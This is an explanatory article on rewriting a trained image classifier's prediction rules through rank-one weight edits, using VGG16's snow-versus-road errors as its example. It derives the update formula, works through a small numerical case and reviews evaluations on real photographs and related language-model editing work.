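# Rewriting a trained image classifier's prediction rules by editing its weights

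## What does it mean to rewrite a classifier's prediction rule?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Rewriting one of its prediction rules means changing some of the numbers inside the trained program so that it treats one thing in a picture, such as snow, the way it already treats another, such as asphalt. The standard example comes from *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021), in which Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran photographs of road scenes in heavy snow through a widely used classifier called VGG16. It labeled pictures of a car wheel and a traffic light "snowplow", a motor scooter "snowmobile", and a racing car "amphibian" (the amphibious vehicle).

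The repair method began with image generators. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) altered a generator of church pictures so that it drew treetops wherever it would have drawn the top of a tower. A year later, Santurkar and colleagues, including Bau, applied the method to classifiers. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of weight change to correct for hidden triggers and misleading features that a classifier has learned from its training data.

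### Why snow can change the label

A prediction rule is a dependence of the classifier's output on a concept, which is any part or property of an image that people can name. Two examples are "road raises the score for car" and "snow raises the score for snowplow". The classifier learns such rules during training, when its weights are adjusted on labelled photographs until the correct label tends to score highest. Any feature that helps with this gains influence, whether or not it belongs to the object. If most pictures of snowplows contain snow and most pictures of scooters do not, then snow is good evidence for a snowplow, at least in the training pictures.

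A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cows. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. A network can also mislabel an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) mentions that freight cars often appear with graffiti in a standard set of training photographs.

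*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a single formal definition of a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a rule that does well on new images drawn from the same source as the training images but badly on images that differ from them systematically. Such a difference, for example heavy snow on roads, is called a distribution shift. Under this definition, people can detect a shortcut only after finding a shift that makes it fail, and they must also decide which rule was intended.

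Models newer than VGG16 also rely on context. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, ordered by how closely the background's usual class resembles the object's class. Across 35 models, accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the least similar pairings than for the most similar. The researchers also erased the object, filled in the hole and classified what remained. Six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. Pasting leaves traces, so comparing composites with untouched photographs would overstate the effect of context. The decline among the composites is cleaner evidence because they all went through the same pasting.

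In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with ordinary photographs. They compared pictures of objects in usual combinations (a skateboard with a person) and unusual ones (a skateboard with a cat). Across five families of current models, scores were 5 to 11 points lower on the unusual combinations. More training data did not narrow the gap, and larger models narrowed it but did not close it.

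Context is still normally useful to a classifier. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on plain backgrounds, accuracy dropped by 12 to 16 points. An engineer who wants to repair the snowplow error therefore has to be careful, because the rule that fails on the scooter probably helps classify other pictures correctly.

### What there is to edit

A neural network such as VGG16 is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, combines them using its weights (numbers learned during training), applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer outputs a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. VGG16's classes come from ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 images for testing.

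VGG16 is also a convolutional network, so most of its layers preserve the layout of the picture. By the last group of convolutional layers, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has become a grid of 14 by 14 positions, with a vector of 512 numbers at each. Each vector describes the patch of the photograph at its position and some of what surrounds it. In a photograph of a snowy street, some vectors describe snow and others describe a wheel.

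Concept-level editing depends on a convolutional layer applying the same weights at every position of every image. If an edit changes how the layer responds to the vector for snow, the response also changes wherever a similar vector appears, in any photograph of any class. The method makes a small correction to one layer's weights that changes the response to the snow vector while affecting the response to other vectors as little as possible.

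All of this assumes that a single vector represents snow. Bau and colleagues had some evidence for this assumption in their church generator, where one vector matched places with similar content across many images. A classifier might be less orderly, because its training rewards correct labels and doesn't require it to represent each concept with a single vector. Whether a concept has a usable vector therefore has to be checked case by case.

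Much of the later work concerns a different sort of classifier called CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N matching pairs and adjusts the weights so that the N true pairs have similar vectors and the N² − N false pairings have dissimilar ones.

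CLIP can classify an image by turning the image and each class name into vectors, then picking the name whose vector is closest to the image's. Anyone can therefore change the classes without retraining by editing the list of names. With ImageNet's class names, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, without using any of ImageNet's training images. But in experiments by Bersch and colleagues, CLIP's accuracy declined when backgrounds were mismatched, as did that of the other models.

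### Correcting an image, a class or a concept

Suppose an engineer wants to fix the classifier's error on the photograph of the car wheel in the snow. The engineer might mean at least three things by that.

The smallest request is to correct the label of one image, such as a photograph of a car wheel in snow that the network labels "snowplow". The network can satisfy this request by memorising the photograph, and it may still label other car wheels in snow as snowplows.

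A larger request is that the network correctly label every car wheel in a snowy scene. Memorising is no longer enough, but the request doesn't cover other classes, such as motor scooters and traffic lights. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) works at about this level. The user supplies one misclassified image and its correct label, for example a volleyball scene that the network classified as basketball. The edit counts as general if it also corrects similar images, such as others from the same category.

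Santurkar and colleagues wanted a classifier to treat snow as road wherever it appears. Only a request like this, which mentions no class, rewrites a prediction rule at the level of a concept. They specified it with an exemplar, a pair of images that differ only in the concept. The original was an ImageNet photograph of a police van on a road, and they made the altered copy by marking the road by hand and replacing it with a snow texture. They then changed one layer's weights so that the layer produced the same output for the snowy patches in the copy as for the road patches in the original. The calculation did not use the label "police van", so a successful edit should help with fire engines and racing cars as much as police vans. On their snow photographs, the edit did raise accuracy for several classes besides the one in the exemplar.

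Yang, Huang and colleagues object that this asks a lot of the user, who must know in advance which concept causes the error, where it is in the image and which familiar concept should replace it. I think the objection is fair, because although the cause is obvious with a snowy road, an engineer looking at a few hundred unexplained errors may have no candidate concept. Editing from a misclassified image and its label requires much less insight, but it leaves open what rule the network should learn from the correction. Further training, the more familiar remedy, has the same problem.

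### Why more data is an indirect instruction

The usual way to repair a classifier is to collect labelled images of the situations it handles badly and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on those images. Santurkar and colleagues distinguish local fine-tuning, which changes the weights of a single layer, from global fine-tuning, which changes that layer and every later one. Even global fine-tuning leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

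Collecting the pictures can be hard (cows on beaches are scarce), but a deeper problem is that labels give the training procedure the correct answer without the reason for it. For example, fine-tuning on one labelled photograph of a police van on snow adjusts the weights to raise the score for "police van" on that photograph, and many different adjustments would do this. The network could learn to treat snow as road. It could also memorise the photograph, raise the score for "police van" on every image, or learn a new rule that snow means police van.

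Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. The intended rule was shape, but position fitted the training images equally well, so the network could not have learned from those images which rule was intended.

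Santurkar and colleagues ask whether a classifier fine-tuned on cars with wooden wheels will also recognise scooters and trucks with wooden wheels. It might, but training on the labelled cars does not guarantee it. With a concept-level edit, one specifies directly that the classifier should process a wooden wheel as it would a standard one.

How indirect this approach is depends on the data. A collection with every kind of vehicle in every kind of snow would rule out most of the unwanted solutions, and an engineer who has one may not need to edit the weights. Partial changes to the data achieve less. Gairola and colleagues pasted objects that rarely appear together into training images, which cut the performance gap between usual and unusual combinations of objects by up to 23.0 points on synthetic scenes. On real photographs, where the gaps were 5 to 11 points, the reduction was at most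 1.6 points.

Local fine-tuning and editing can both change the same layer using the same pair of images. Fine-tuning adjusts the layer's weights so that the network predicts the right label, whereas editing adjusts them so that the layer itself produces a particular output. Editing also restricts the form of the weight change.

### Three tests of an edit

Researchers judge edits by three criteria, which Yang, Huang and colleagues define formally. Here f(x; θ) is the label that a classifier with weights θ assigns to image x, and θ′ denotes the weights after the edit.

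- Reliability: the edit works on the image used to make it. If the correct label of that image x is y, then f(x; θ′) = y.
- Generalisation: the edit works on neighbouring images that played no part in making it. For every neighbour z with correct label w, f(z; θ′) = w.
- Locality: predictions on all other images stay as they were. For every z outside the neighbourhood, f(z; θ′) = f(z; θ).

In the snow case, reliability means that the classifier labels the altered police van "police van". Locality, as defined here, requires unrelated predictions to stay the same even if they were wrong, so fixing an unrelated error would make an edit less local.

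Most of the difficulty is in defining "neighbouring". Yang, Huang and colleagues treat two images as neighbours if they are similar in meaning, for instance if they show the same category. For a rewrite of snow to road, the neighbourhood must include every vehicle on a snowy street, whatever its category. A photograph of a sunny kitchen is clearly outside it.

ImageNet also has a class called "ski". Photographs of skis contain snow, so taken literally, a request to treat snow as road wherever it appears covers them too, though no user wants that. Skis are thin and fill little of the frame, so the snow around them is probably a good part of the evidence for the label. An edit that turned every kind of snow into road would remove that evidence. A weaker edit that left the ski class intact might also miss streets where the snow is dirtier or deeper than in the exemplar. Generalisation and locality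 conflict here because snow is a distraction in some classes and a legitimate clue in others, such as skis and real snowplows.

Santurkar and colleagues checked for this damage on the 246 ImageNet test images in which an automatic detector found snow. Accuracy on them fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct predictions. The drop is small, but it is averaged over every class with snow in the picture, including any that the classifier can recognise well without it, so accuracy on skis alone could have fallen further.

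## How can a change to one layer's weights redirect a concept?

Redirecting a layer's vector for snow on a road also affects similar vectors, such as those for snow beside a ski. A short calculation gives the size of this effect. Bau and colleagues derived the core of the calculation in 2020 for image generators, by treating a layer as a memory and working out how to overwrite one entry.

### A layer as a memory

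In its simplest form, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. At each image position, the input vector is the key, k, and the output vector is the value, v, so v = Wk. The edit from snow to road replaces W with a matrix, W′, that turns the snow key into the road value and leaves other outputs nearly unchanged.

An associative memory is a store that returns an item when given its cue. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) counts Teuvo Kohonen's version, from 1972, among the earliest formal ones. Kohonen's memory is a matrix. To store a pair, one multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a matrix written vkᵀ (the outer product of the two vectors), and adds this to the matrix already there. Multiplying the finished matrix by one of the keys, kⱼ, gives

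Wkⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀkⱼ)

The bracket is the dot product of two keys, which is zero when they are perpendicular. If all the keys are perpendicular and have length one, only vⱼ remains and recall is perfect. If they aren't perpendicular, some of the other values get mixed into the answer. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) calls this cross-talk.

The number of mutually perpendicular keys can't exceed the number of entries in each key. Keys in the last convolutional layers of VGG16 have 512 entries, and a classifier with a thousand classes surely has to handle more than 512 kinds of image patch, so some keys will overlap. Kohonen handled overlapping keys by giving up exact recall and choosing the W that minimizes the total squared error over all stored pairs.

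Nobody stored pairs in VGG16 this way, of course. The memory is a way of describing the finished layer.

### What the edits did to image generators

Bau and colleagues tried the idea mainly on StyleGAN v2, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. In one edit, a user copied a rider's hat from one generated picture, pasted it onto a horse's head in another and pointed to four more horse heads. After a change to a single layer, the generator drew hats on horses in many poses and settings, although its training pictures contained no horses in hats. An edit took about eight seconds on one graphics card.

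The researchers edited a generator of church pictures to draw spires instead of domes, then checked 10,000 images with an automatic labelling program. The edit correctly changed 92% of the dome pixels, whereas fine-tuning all the generator's weights to do the same correctly changed 41%. Fine-tuning also disturbed the rest of the picture far more, scoring 0.36 on a learned measure of visible difference, where zero means identical, against 0.02 for the edit. Turning domes into trees was harder, with the edit correctly changing 49% of the dome pixels and fine-tuning 10%.

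The edits were more precise than effective. In a generator of faces, an edit meant to add open-mouthed smiles raised the proportion of smiling faces only from 78% to 84%. Copying the smile's pixels directly into each image raised it to 95% but changed the rest of the face about eight times as much.

Edits could also remove things from the generated images. The church generator had learned to reproduce stock-photo watermarks, and 1,000 of its images contained 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. A rank-one update, the kind of weight change derived below, removed all of them.

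Of the edits Bau and colleagues made, the one most like a change of prediction rule was to a generator of kitchen scenes, which had learned that windows go with bright reflections on tables. They reversed this with a rank-one update to one layer, so that adding a window to the wall made the table darker. The edit changed how one object affects another elsewhere in the picture. An engineer wants to make the same kind of change when a classifier labels a scooter as a snowmobile because there is snow in the picture.

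### Deriving the update

Suppose the layer has stored many pairs (kᵢ, vᵢ), with the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. The key statistics matrix is C = KKᵀ, the sum of each key's outer product with itself. For any unit vector u, uᵀCu is the sum of the squared components of all the keys along u, so it is largest in the directions the layer uses most.

Let k∗ be the key to redirect and v∗ its new value. The goal is to find weights W′ that minimize the total error on the stored pairs, Σ‖vᵢ − W′kᵢ‖², subject to W′k∗ = v∗.

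The derivation assumes that the original W is already the least-squares fit to the stored pairs, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, state explicitly. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero shows that such a W satisfies

(V − WK)Kᵀ = 0

Now write W′ = W + Δ, where Δ is the change. The error becomes ‖V − WK − ΔK‖². When this is multiplied out, the cross term contains (V − WK)Kᵀ and vanishes, which leaves

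‖V − WK‖² + ‖ΔK‖²

The edit cannot affect the first term, so the task is to minimise ‖ΔK‖², the total squared change in the layer's outputs over all stored keys. The constraint becomes Δk∗ = v∗ − Wk∗.

Each row of Δ produces one entry of the output, so the rows can be solved separately. Write a row as a column vector δ. Its contribution to the cost is δᵀCδ, and the constraint fixes δᵀk∗ at the required change in that entry. At the minimum, by the method of Lagrange multipliers, the gradient of the cost must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint. That means Cδ = λk∗ for some number λ, so

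δ = λC⁻¹k∗

Every row of the change is thus a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k∗. Stacking the multipliers into a column vector Λ gives the update:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

This is a rank-one update, the product of one column and one row. Substituting it into the constraint gives the remaining unknown:

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The vector C⁻¹k∗ determines which inputs the change affects, and it depends only on the key k∗ and the statistics in C. The vector Λ determines how the output changes for those inputs, and only Λ depends on the new value. An engineer can therefore compute C once for a layer and reuse it for any edit there.

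The least-squares assumption looks doubtful for a classifier, since training never fitted W to a list of values. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, start from the aim of preserving the layer's current outputs. They define the stored values as WK, so W fits them perfectly and the same formula follows. On this reading, the update preserves what the layer does now, including its mistakes.

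The formula also requires C to have an inverse. Gupta and colleagues point out that it does as long as the stored keys include as many linearly independent vectors as a key has entries. This is easy to arrange for a 512-entry key in VGG16, because one photograph supplies 196 keys. Santurkar and colleagues computed C from the whole test set, which for 50,000 ImageNet images gives 9.8 million keys.

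### How far the edit spreads

Multiplying the new matrix by any other key k gives

W′k = Wk + s(k)(v∗ − Wk∗), where s(k) = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The edit shifts the output for a key k in the direction from the snow value to the road value, by a fraction s(k) of the distance between them. For k∗ the fraction is 1, so the output moves all the way to the road value. The fraction is zero for keys that the edit doesn't affect. It can be negative, which moves the output the opposite way, and it can exceed 1, for instance when a key points the same way as k∗ but is longer.

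If the snow under a scooter has a key with a fraction of 0.9, the edit generalises to scooters. But if the snow around a pair of skis has the same fraction, the edit also removes most of what the layer contributed to recognising snow there. The formula doesn't include the image's class or the engineer's intent, so wanted generalisation and unwanted side effects are the same quantity evaluated at different keys. Shrinking Λ weakens both. To separate them, the engineer has to pick a different key, different statistics or a different layer, and even that helps only if the two kinds of snow differ somewhere in the network.

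Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, interpret the fraction s(k) geometrically. Multiplying every key by C^(−1/2) "whitens" the keys, stretching and squeezing the space until the keys, taken together, extend equally in every direction. The fraction is then the dot product of the whitened k and the whitened k∗, divided by the squared length of the whitened k∗. If two keys look alike only because both contain something present in nearly every patch, whitening shrinks that shared part and may leave the keys almost perpendicular.

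The researchers then measured these fractions in language models, between the keys for 128 subjects such as people and products. Most were close to zero, but a few were very large. In the first layer of four models, the fraction between the keys for the Russians Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. An edit there that made French Mayakovsky's native language would do the same for Bukovsky, because the update cannot separate two keys that are nearly identical when they reach the layer. Measurements would be needed to tell whether the keys for snow on a ski slope and snow on a street are also this similar in VGG16.

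Small fractions can also do harm, because so many keys receive them. In *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023) used rank-one updates to teach an image generator new objects, such as a particular teddy bear. When they added several updates to one model, they saw visual artefacts even if the prompt mentioned only one of the objects. They suspected that keys with modest fractions were receiving too much of each edit, so they passed the fraction through an S-shaped function that pushes low values towards zero and high values towards one. This gives finer control, but because the function is not linear, it cannot be folded into W and has to remain as an extra step whenever the network runs.

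### A worked example

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, so the layer returns its input unchanged. Suppose it has stored the common key (1, 0) four times and the rare key (0, 1) once. Then C is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1. The edit should send k∗ = (1, 1) to v∗ = (2, 0).

The required change is v∗ − Wk∗ = (1, −1). Dividing each entry of k∗ by the matching diagonal entry of C gives C⁻¹k∗ = (0.25, 1), so k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ = 1.25 and Λ = (1, −1)/1.25 = (0.8, −0.8). The new matrix has rows (1.2, 0.8) and (−0.2, 0.2), and multiplying it by k∗ = (1, 1) gives v∗ = (2, 0).

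The common key receives 20% of the edit (0.25/1.25), and the rare key receives 80% (1/1.25). If the update ignored the statistics by replacing C with the identity, each key would receive half.

| | Output before | Output after, using C | Output after, C replaced by the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common key (1, 0), stored 4 times | (1, 0) | (1.2, −0.2) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Rare key (0, 1), stored once | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
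| Edited key (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Total squared change over the stored keys | | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The last row is a sum over the stored keys, counting each key as often as it occurs. With C in the update, the four common keys contribute 0.08 each and the rare key contributes 1.28, for a total of 1.6. With the identity matrix in place of C, all five keys contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 2.5.

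Using C lowered the total by moving the change from the common key to the rare one. No choice of C could have removed the change altogether, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the edited key and so their fractions always add up to 100%. A user who cared most about the rare key would prefer the version without C, in which that key receives 50% of the edit instead of 80%.

In general, the smallest possible total is ‖v∗ − Wk∗‖² divided by k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗. The divisor is large when k∗ lies along directions that few stored keys use, so a rare concept can be redirected with a small total. In the example, applying the same change of (1, −1) to the rare key would give a total of 2, and applying it to the common key would give 8. Only about 0.5% of ImageNet's test images contain detectable snow, so the total over all of ImageNet can be low even if those few images change a lot.

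### What changes in a real layer

The example edits one key. In the altered photograph of the police van, snow covers many of the 196 positions, each with a slightly different key and its own target value. A rank-one update responds to only one direction, so the method needs a single vector to stand for all the snow keys. Santurkar and colleagues use their top eigenvector, d, which is the direction along which the snow keys have the largest total squared component. The update becomes

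W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Bau and colleagues whiten the keys before they look for this direction, so that features that snow shares with every other patch count for less. They also allow several directions when one is not enough. Their dome-to-spire edit used ten directions and their dome-to-tree edit used one.

With many keys and one direction, usually no Λ satisfies W′k∗ = v∗ at every position. The best Λ keeps the total error over the positions small. Snow keys that differ from d receive either more or less than the full edit, even within the photograph used to make the edit.

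In the convolutional generator layer that Bau and colleagues describe, each key has 512 numbers and contributes to a 3 by 3 block of output positions with 256 numbers each. Laid out as a matrix, the weights have 2,304 rows and 512 columns, or about 1.18 million numbers. Once C and d have fixed the direction, only the 2,304 numbers in Λ remain free. This is a large part of why a single example can be enough. By contrast, when Bau and colleagues adjusted all the weights of a generator, it quickly fitted the look of the examples without learning a general rule.

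However, the 3 by 3 blocks overlap, so the output at any position sums contributions from nine neighbouring keys. At the edge of a snowy area, some of these come from snow and some from the van. The memory description works best when neighbouring positions are fairly independent. To check for this independence, Bau and colleagues used their generators to render small patches of features in isolation and compared them with same-sized patches cut from complete pictures. In StyleGAN v2, the match was good enough at layers 6 to 11. A classifier does not generate images, so this check does not transfer directly to VGG16.

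The larger departure from the algebra is the nonlinearity. Santurkar and colleagues treat three operations as one layer: the convolution, a normalisation step that rescales its outputs, and a function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. They change only the convolution's weights, but they take the target values from the end of the sequence. Because ReLU turns both −1 and −100 into zero, a target of zero does not determine what the convolution should produce, and the formula for Λ no longer applies. Instead they search for Λ by gradient descent, making small repeated adjustments that reduce

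Σ‖v∗ᵢⱼ − f(k∗ᵢⱼ; W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ)‖

Here f is the whole three-part layer, and the sum runs over the snowy positions (i, j). The search takes tens of thousands of steps but only a little over a minute.

This kind of search may not reach the answer a formula would give. Bau and colleagues tried two ways of finding the change. One adjusted Λ directly, while the other adjusted the layer's weights freely and projected the change back onto the permitted directions every ten steps. Both look for a change of the same restricted form, so an exact solver would do equally well with either method. In practice, projection correctly changed 92% of the dome pixels and scored 0.02 for disturbance elsewhere, compared with 80% and 0.10 for direct adjustment.

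As in the linear case, the convolution's contribution for any key k changes by exactly Λ times the number dᵀC⁻¹k, so up to that point we know how strongly the edit affects different keys relative to one another. We no longer know this after the ReLU, because an output that was far below zero may stay at zero and show no change, while one that was just below zero may become active.

The proof that C⁻¹k∗ is the least damaging direction covers only the squared change in the outputs of a purely linear layer. Bau and colleagues used the same direction to restrict the search in nonlinear layers, where the evidence that it helps is experimental. When they removed the restriction but still edited only one layer, disturbance outside the domes rose from 0.02 to 0.29. Classifiers also need to be tested without the rank limit, since they may not show the same result. Another weakness is that C describes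 only the images used to compute it. Yang and colleagues' 2026 work on hidden triggers analyses what goes wrong when the new key lies outside the range of the stored ones.

### The same algebra in language and translation models

In language models the formula for Λ applies exactly, because the layer usually edited is a plain matrix multiplication. Meng and colleagues used it to change single facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. The key is the vector that enters the layer at the end of the subject's name, averaged over texts with random openings. Gradient descent finds a value that makes the model output "Paris", and C is computed from a sample of Wikipedia text.

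They tested 7,500 such false facts, editing one at a time. After an edit, the model ranked the new answer above the old one for essentially all of the original prompts and for 96% of paraphrases. For closely related subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it ranked the correct answer above the new one in 75% of cases, compared with 78% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer did about as well on the original prompts and reached 88% on paraphrases, but only 40% on the related subjects. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same update to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

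A small change at one layer can still change the model's output a lot. In *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models*, Raunak and Menezes (2022) applied the exact formula to an English-to-German translation model to try to correct four errors in separate edits. Before editing, the model scored 32.9 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. After the plain rank-one updates, it scored 31.2, 28.4, 19.0 and 17.4. Randomly discarding part of each update brought the scores back to between 29.8 and 32.6. With this change, one edit removed the invented translation it targeted, and the other three worked on 10, 8 and 2 of their 10 test sentences.

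Ordinary translation quality fell even though the update was constructed to change the layer's outputs as little as possible in total. That total weights every unit of change equally, but later layers respond more to some changes than to others. A classifier also has later layers, or at least a final scoring step, between the edited weights and the label, so ‖ΔK‖² cannot replace counting the predictions an edit has changed.

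## Can one altered photograph repair a classifier on real images?

Santurkar and colleagues ran two tests on real photographs, using the same procedure in both. They made each edit from a single exemplar and counted the predictions that changed. In the first test, they edited VGG16 to treat snowy roads as ordinary roads. In the second, they edited CLIP to ignore the word "iPod" on a piece of paper stuck to a teapot or a mug.

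### From an exemplar to new weights

For the snow test, the steps were as follows:

1. Choose a photograph of a police van on a road. It came from ImageNet's test images, so the network had not trained on it.
2. Mark the road by hand.
3. Paste a snow texture over the marked area. The texture came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site.
4. Run the altered photograph through the network as far as the chosen layer, and record the vectors that enter the layer. These are the keys.
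5. Run the original photograph through the network up to and including that layer, and record the vectors that leave it. These are the values.
6. Pair each key with the value at the same position, and search for the rank-one update that best turns the keys into the values.

The keys come from the altered photograph because the edited network must handle snow, while the values come from the original because the later layers already handle road well. Pairing by position works because the two photographs are identical outside the road. With several exemplars, the user pools the pairs from all of them.

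None of these steps uses a class label. The calculation stops at the edited layer, so it neither computes a score for "police van" nor optimises for a higher one. But the edit copies whatever the network does with the original photograph. If the network had mislabelled the van on a bare road, a perfect edit would reproduce the mistake on snow.

The method can fit the update at the marked positions alone, but in both tests on real photographs Santurkar and colleagues fitted every position in the layer's grid, including those on the van. This makes sense for a late layer such as the last convolutional layer of VGG16, where each key can depend on a square up to 164 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Snow pasted on the road therefore also alters the keys for the van. Fitting the whole grid pairs those altered keys with the van's original values. Fitting the whole grid also restrains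 the update, because the layer's output is already nearly right wherever the snow has little influence, and any change there counts as an error.

### The layer and the settings

Within the chosen layer, the edit changes only the convolution. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, describe a simple way to add a rank-one update to a convolution. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, each output vector depends on a 3 by 3 block of keys, and each of the nine places in the block has its own 512 by 512 matrix. Brown and colleagues add the update only to the central matrix, so it responds to snow only at the position where the snow is, while the original weights still combine all nine keys. The column Λ therefore has 512 numbers, compared with 4,608 if the update covers all nine places. The whole convolution has about 2.36 million weights.

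Editing residual networks such as ResNet-50 takes more care. These networks group their layers into blocks, and a skip connection adds each block's input, x, to the output of the layers inside, F(x), so the block outputs x + F(x). If an edit to one of the inner layers replaces snow with road, the skip connection still adds the unedited x, snow included, which can weaken or cancel the edit.

Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last convolution before the addition and treated the addition as part of the layer. The target value v is then the block's output for the original photograph, after the addition. Leaving aside the normalisation and ReLU, the convolution has to produce v − x, where x is the skip connection's contribution, so it can subtract the snow that arrives through the skip connection.

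For both tests they chose the last layer of this kind in the network and ran the search for 20,000 steps with a step size of 0.0001. The search used Adam, a common form of gradient descent that moves each number by at most roughly the step size per step, so an entry of Λ could move by about 2 in total (20,000 × 0.0001). The number and size of the steps therefore limit both how strong the edit can become and how closely it fits the exemplar.

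Santurkar and colleagues chose these settings by hand, using values that had worked consistently in a much larger study with synthetic images. They had too few photographs to set some aside for tuning, and tuning on the test photographs could have made the results look better than they were. They found, however, that doing so would have given similar results.

This makes the results more credible, but it also means the edits relied on more than one photograph. The layer, the number of steps and the step size came from the synthetic study, and the key statistics came from a full set of test images. An engineer with only the police van photograph would have to get these some other way. The method does save the engineer from collecting labelled pictures of vehicles in snow, which is usually the difficult part.

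### Vehicles on snow

Santurkar and colleagues chose seven ImageNet classes whose pictures often contain roads: racing car, army tank, fire truck, car wheel, traffic light, school bus and motor scooter. They searched Flickr for each class name followed by "on snow" and kept the photographs that clearly showed the object and a snowy road. The resulting test set had about 130 photographs, with about 20 per class except for traffic lights, which had only nine.

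None of the seven classes is "police van", and the snow in these photographs was real, so an edit that had only memorised the police van or its pasted texture should not have helped. The description of the search also doesn't mention picking photographs that VGG16 got wrong. In a set made up entirely of errors, accuracy could not fall, so even a random change to the weights might appear to help.

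The edit consistently raised accuracy across multiple classes. It corrected the classifier's predictions on several photographs, including ones of a racing car, a motor scooter, a car wheel and a traffic light. Santurkar and colleagues plotted each class's accuracy before and after the edit in a bar chart without printing the values, so readers can see that accuracy rose but not exactly by how much.

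They also fine-tuned VGG16 on the same exemplar, this time with the label "police van". Local fine-tuning changed only the last convolutional layer, and global fine-tuning also changed the fully connected layers after it, which contain about 124 million weights. Neither improved accuracy on the snow photographs, perhaps because the network learned something about police vans, or about that one picture, instead of about snow.

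#### How much 130 photographs can settle

Each photograph accounts for 5 percentage points of accuracy in a class of 20, and for 11 among the nine photographs of traffic lights. If a classifier gets half of 20 photographs right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about ±22 points. For all 130 photographs together, the margin is about ±9 points.

Comparing predictions before and after an edit is more precise than this, because the photographs are the same both times and only those whose predictions change matter. Suppose an edit corrects the predictions for four school buses, raising accuracy for that class by 20 points. This is weak evidence, because if each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all four would be improvements one time in 16. If the edit changed 20 outcomes across the full set and 15 were improvements, accuracy would rise by only about 8 points, but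 chance alone would produce at least 15 improvements about 2% of the time. The test can therefore support a claim that the edit helps overall much better than a claim about any particular class.

Classes also differ greatly in difficulty, so an average over seven of them depends heavily on which seven are chosen. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (Kim and Do, 2025) used the same seven classes to test vision transformers, a newer kind of classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. One of the models averaged 55.2% before any editing, with a standard deviation of 24.6 points between classes.

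The result also depends partly on chance in the choice of exemplar, which a larger set of photographs would not address. The snow test used one police van, one snow texture and one edit. A different van or a dirtier patch of snow would have produced different keys and a different update. Measuring how much the result varies between exemplars requires many edits, which is one reason to run a synthetic study as well as a real one.

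#### Why the edit may have worked

The comparison with fine-tuning shows which procedure helps more given one altered photograph. It doesn't show why, because editing and local fine-tuning differ both in their target (a layer's output for editing, a label for fine-tuning) and in how freely they can change the weights.

Brown and colleagues tried methods that fall between the two. In one, they adjusted all the weights of a single layer so that it gave the same output for the altered image as for the original. This keeps the target used in editing but drops the rank limit. In another, called direct low-rank editing, they kept both the target and the rank limit but let gradient descent find the row of the update as well as the column, without using the key statistics.

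Brown and colleagues applied both methods to VGG16 on the snow task and tested them on the same collection of real photographs. Each method raised accuracy on the snow photographs but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Matching a layer's output can therefore help even without the rank limit, and a rank-one edit can help without the statistics matrix C. They concluded from their wider experiments, which used synthetic images, that much of the original method's effectiveness comes from the rank limit alone.

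Direct low-rank editing did worse than the other methods on synthetic test images that the researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted, so the theory behind C may still be useful. The success of the snow edit is not good evidence for that theory, though, because a simpler update also works.

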